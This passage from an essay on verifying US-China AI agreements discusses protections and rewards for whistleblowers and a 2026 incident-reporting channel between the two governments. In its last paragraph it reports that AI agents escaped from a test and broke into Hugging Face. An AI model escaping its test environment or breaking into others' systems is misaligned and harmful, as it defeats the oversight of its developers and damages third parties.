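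Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognize a lie, and having them regularly meet foreign inspectors in person, so that reporting would not require a dangerous secret contact. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

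California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it covers reports to American authorities, not to foreign inspectors. A Chinese or American engineer who told the other country's inspectors about a secret training run would now risk prosecution as a spy. For Daley's agreement to rely on whistleblowers, both governments would have to make such reports legal, and employees would have to trust that they wouldn't be punished for making them.

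The most concrete step so far is a channel for reporting incidents. American and Chinese negotiators held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

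Two months later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But this promise is about how armies use AI, and it includes no way to check compliance. By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel was in use.

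If the channel comes into use, it will be most valuable after an accident. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, American officials could have used the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials might not have believed them, but they would at least have had an explanation other than a deliberate attack. A model that became much more capable without escaping or damaging anything would probably not count as an incident, so neither government would have to mention it.
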